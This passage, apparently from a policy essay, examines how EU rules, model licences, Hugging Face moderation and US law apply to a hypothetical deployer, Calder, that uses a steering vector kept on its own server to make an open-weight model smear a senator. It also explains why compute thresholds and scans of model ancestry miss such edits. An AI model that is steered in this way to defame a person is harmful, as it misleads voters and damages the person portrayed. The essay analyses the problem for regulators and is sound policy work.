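The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Making a steering vector from 1,000 texts of 200 tokens requires only running the model, at about two operations per parameter per token:

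steering vector = 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁵) = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

That is too little by a factor of 75 million. Strictly, the total is zero, because for a model of this size the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens of hostile text would also fall short, by a factor of 500,000.

The one-third threshold is a rule of thumb. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding. But making a model portray one senator more coldly hardly affects its generality or capabilities, so Calder would probably not meet that test either. Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification. The FAQ defends the high threshold as a way to let developers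 build on existing models without excessive burden.

The Commission's new powers therefore do little about steering. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Lowering the compute threshold would not fix this, because a vector that makes a model smear Tolvick takes as much computation as one that makes its restaurant reviews warmer. Any limit low enough to catch the first would also catch thousands of harmless edits. Calder's clearest European duties come from the rules on election systems and published text, which depend on what a system is for.

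### Licences, hosting sites and American law

Some developers forbid smears in their licence terms. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.1 bans creating defamatory content and impersonating people without consent, and Google's policy for Gemma 3 has similar bans. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the model. Apache 2.0 and Google's Gemma terms both require people who distribute modified files to mark them as modified. Calder changes no model file, so these rules probably do not apply to it.

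A licence is a private agreement, so normally only the developer can enforce it, and the developer has to learn of the breach first. Nikolić and colleagues mention a reported case in which a Llama model went into military use against its licence. Even if the developer ended the licence, users would still have their copies of the model. European law also discourages strict terms, because a model loses its open-source exemptions if its licence restricts use too much. The European Commission accepts proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, but it is unclear whether a ban on defamation would qualify.

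Hugging Face's content rules prohibit defamation, deliberate deception and impersonation. But its moderators cannot tell from a model's weights whether it defames someone, so they would usually depend on complaints. The site could automatically check whether models come from the parent models their uploaders list. Scanning 2.9 million repositories with modelDNA, at two minutes each, would take one computer 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days. The scan would expose some false claims about ancestry, but it would not detect a steering vector kept on Calder's server.

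No known American law or bill is aimed at steering. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and is mainly about catastrophic risks. From January 2027, the state's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, bars sites that host model weights from knowingly offering systems that lack the required marks on generated content. The Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

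Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue over harmful AI systems much as they sue over defective products, and it would treat a deployer as a developer if they substantially modify a system. That comes closer to covering Calder's conduct, although a court would have to decide whether steering is a substantial modification. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

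### What lawmakers could require

Mandatory disclosure is the cheapest option for honest companies, but a rule covering every change would produce so many notices that nobody would read them, because users keep publishing variants of open-weight models and deployers constantly adjust their prompts. The narrower election rule would avoid this by covering only altered portrayals of particular people. If it applied only to public services, a researcher who steers a model in a laboratory would not have to disclose anything. But the rule would need a way to check deployers such as Calder.

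Audits of running systems would supply that check. They are the most intrusive option, since inspectors would see proprietary code and possibly users' conversations. A small firm might also be unable to pay for one. Attestation costs less per answer but requires recent hardware and public source code. Limiting the duty to large services, as the Digital Services Act does, would leave out local voting guides. Election offices and newspapers could partly fill that gap without a new law by recommending only guides whose operators publish their serving code and attest to running it.

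If deployers are liable, regulators don't need to inspect them routinely. A firm that might have to pay for a smear has a reason to check signatures, refuse undocumented checkpoints and keep records. Legislators could strengthen the incentive by reducing damages for firms that took those steps. But someone has to discover the harm first, and nervous firms may block all discussion of candidates. Hobbyists who run a chatbot for a few hundred people might shut it down, while large companies would buy insurance.

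Restricting the release of weights or feature dictionaries looks like the weakest option. People would keep the copies they already have, and developers in other countries could go on publishing. Withholding dictionaries would achieve even less, because steering does not require one. Restrictions would also seriously hinder research, since much of the work on how models register unfamiliar names used open weights, and most methods for comparing suspect checkpoints require them. The case for restriction would be stronger if a future dictionary let people alter the portrayal of one chosen person without affecting the model's other output. Developers can test a dictionary for this before they release it.
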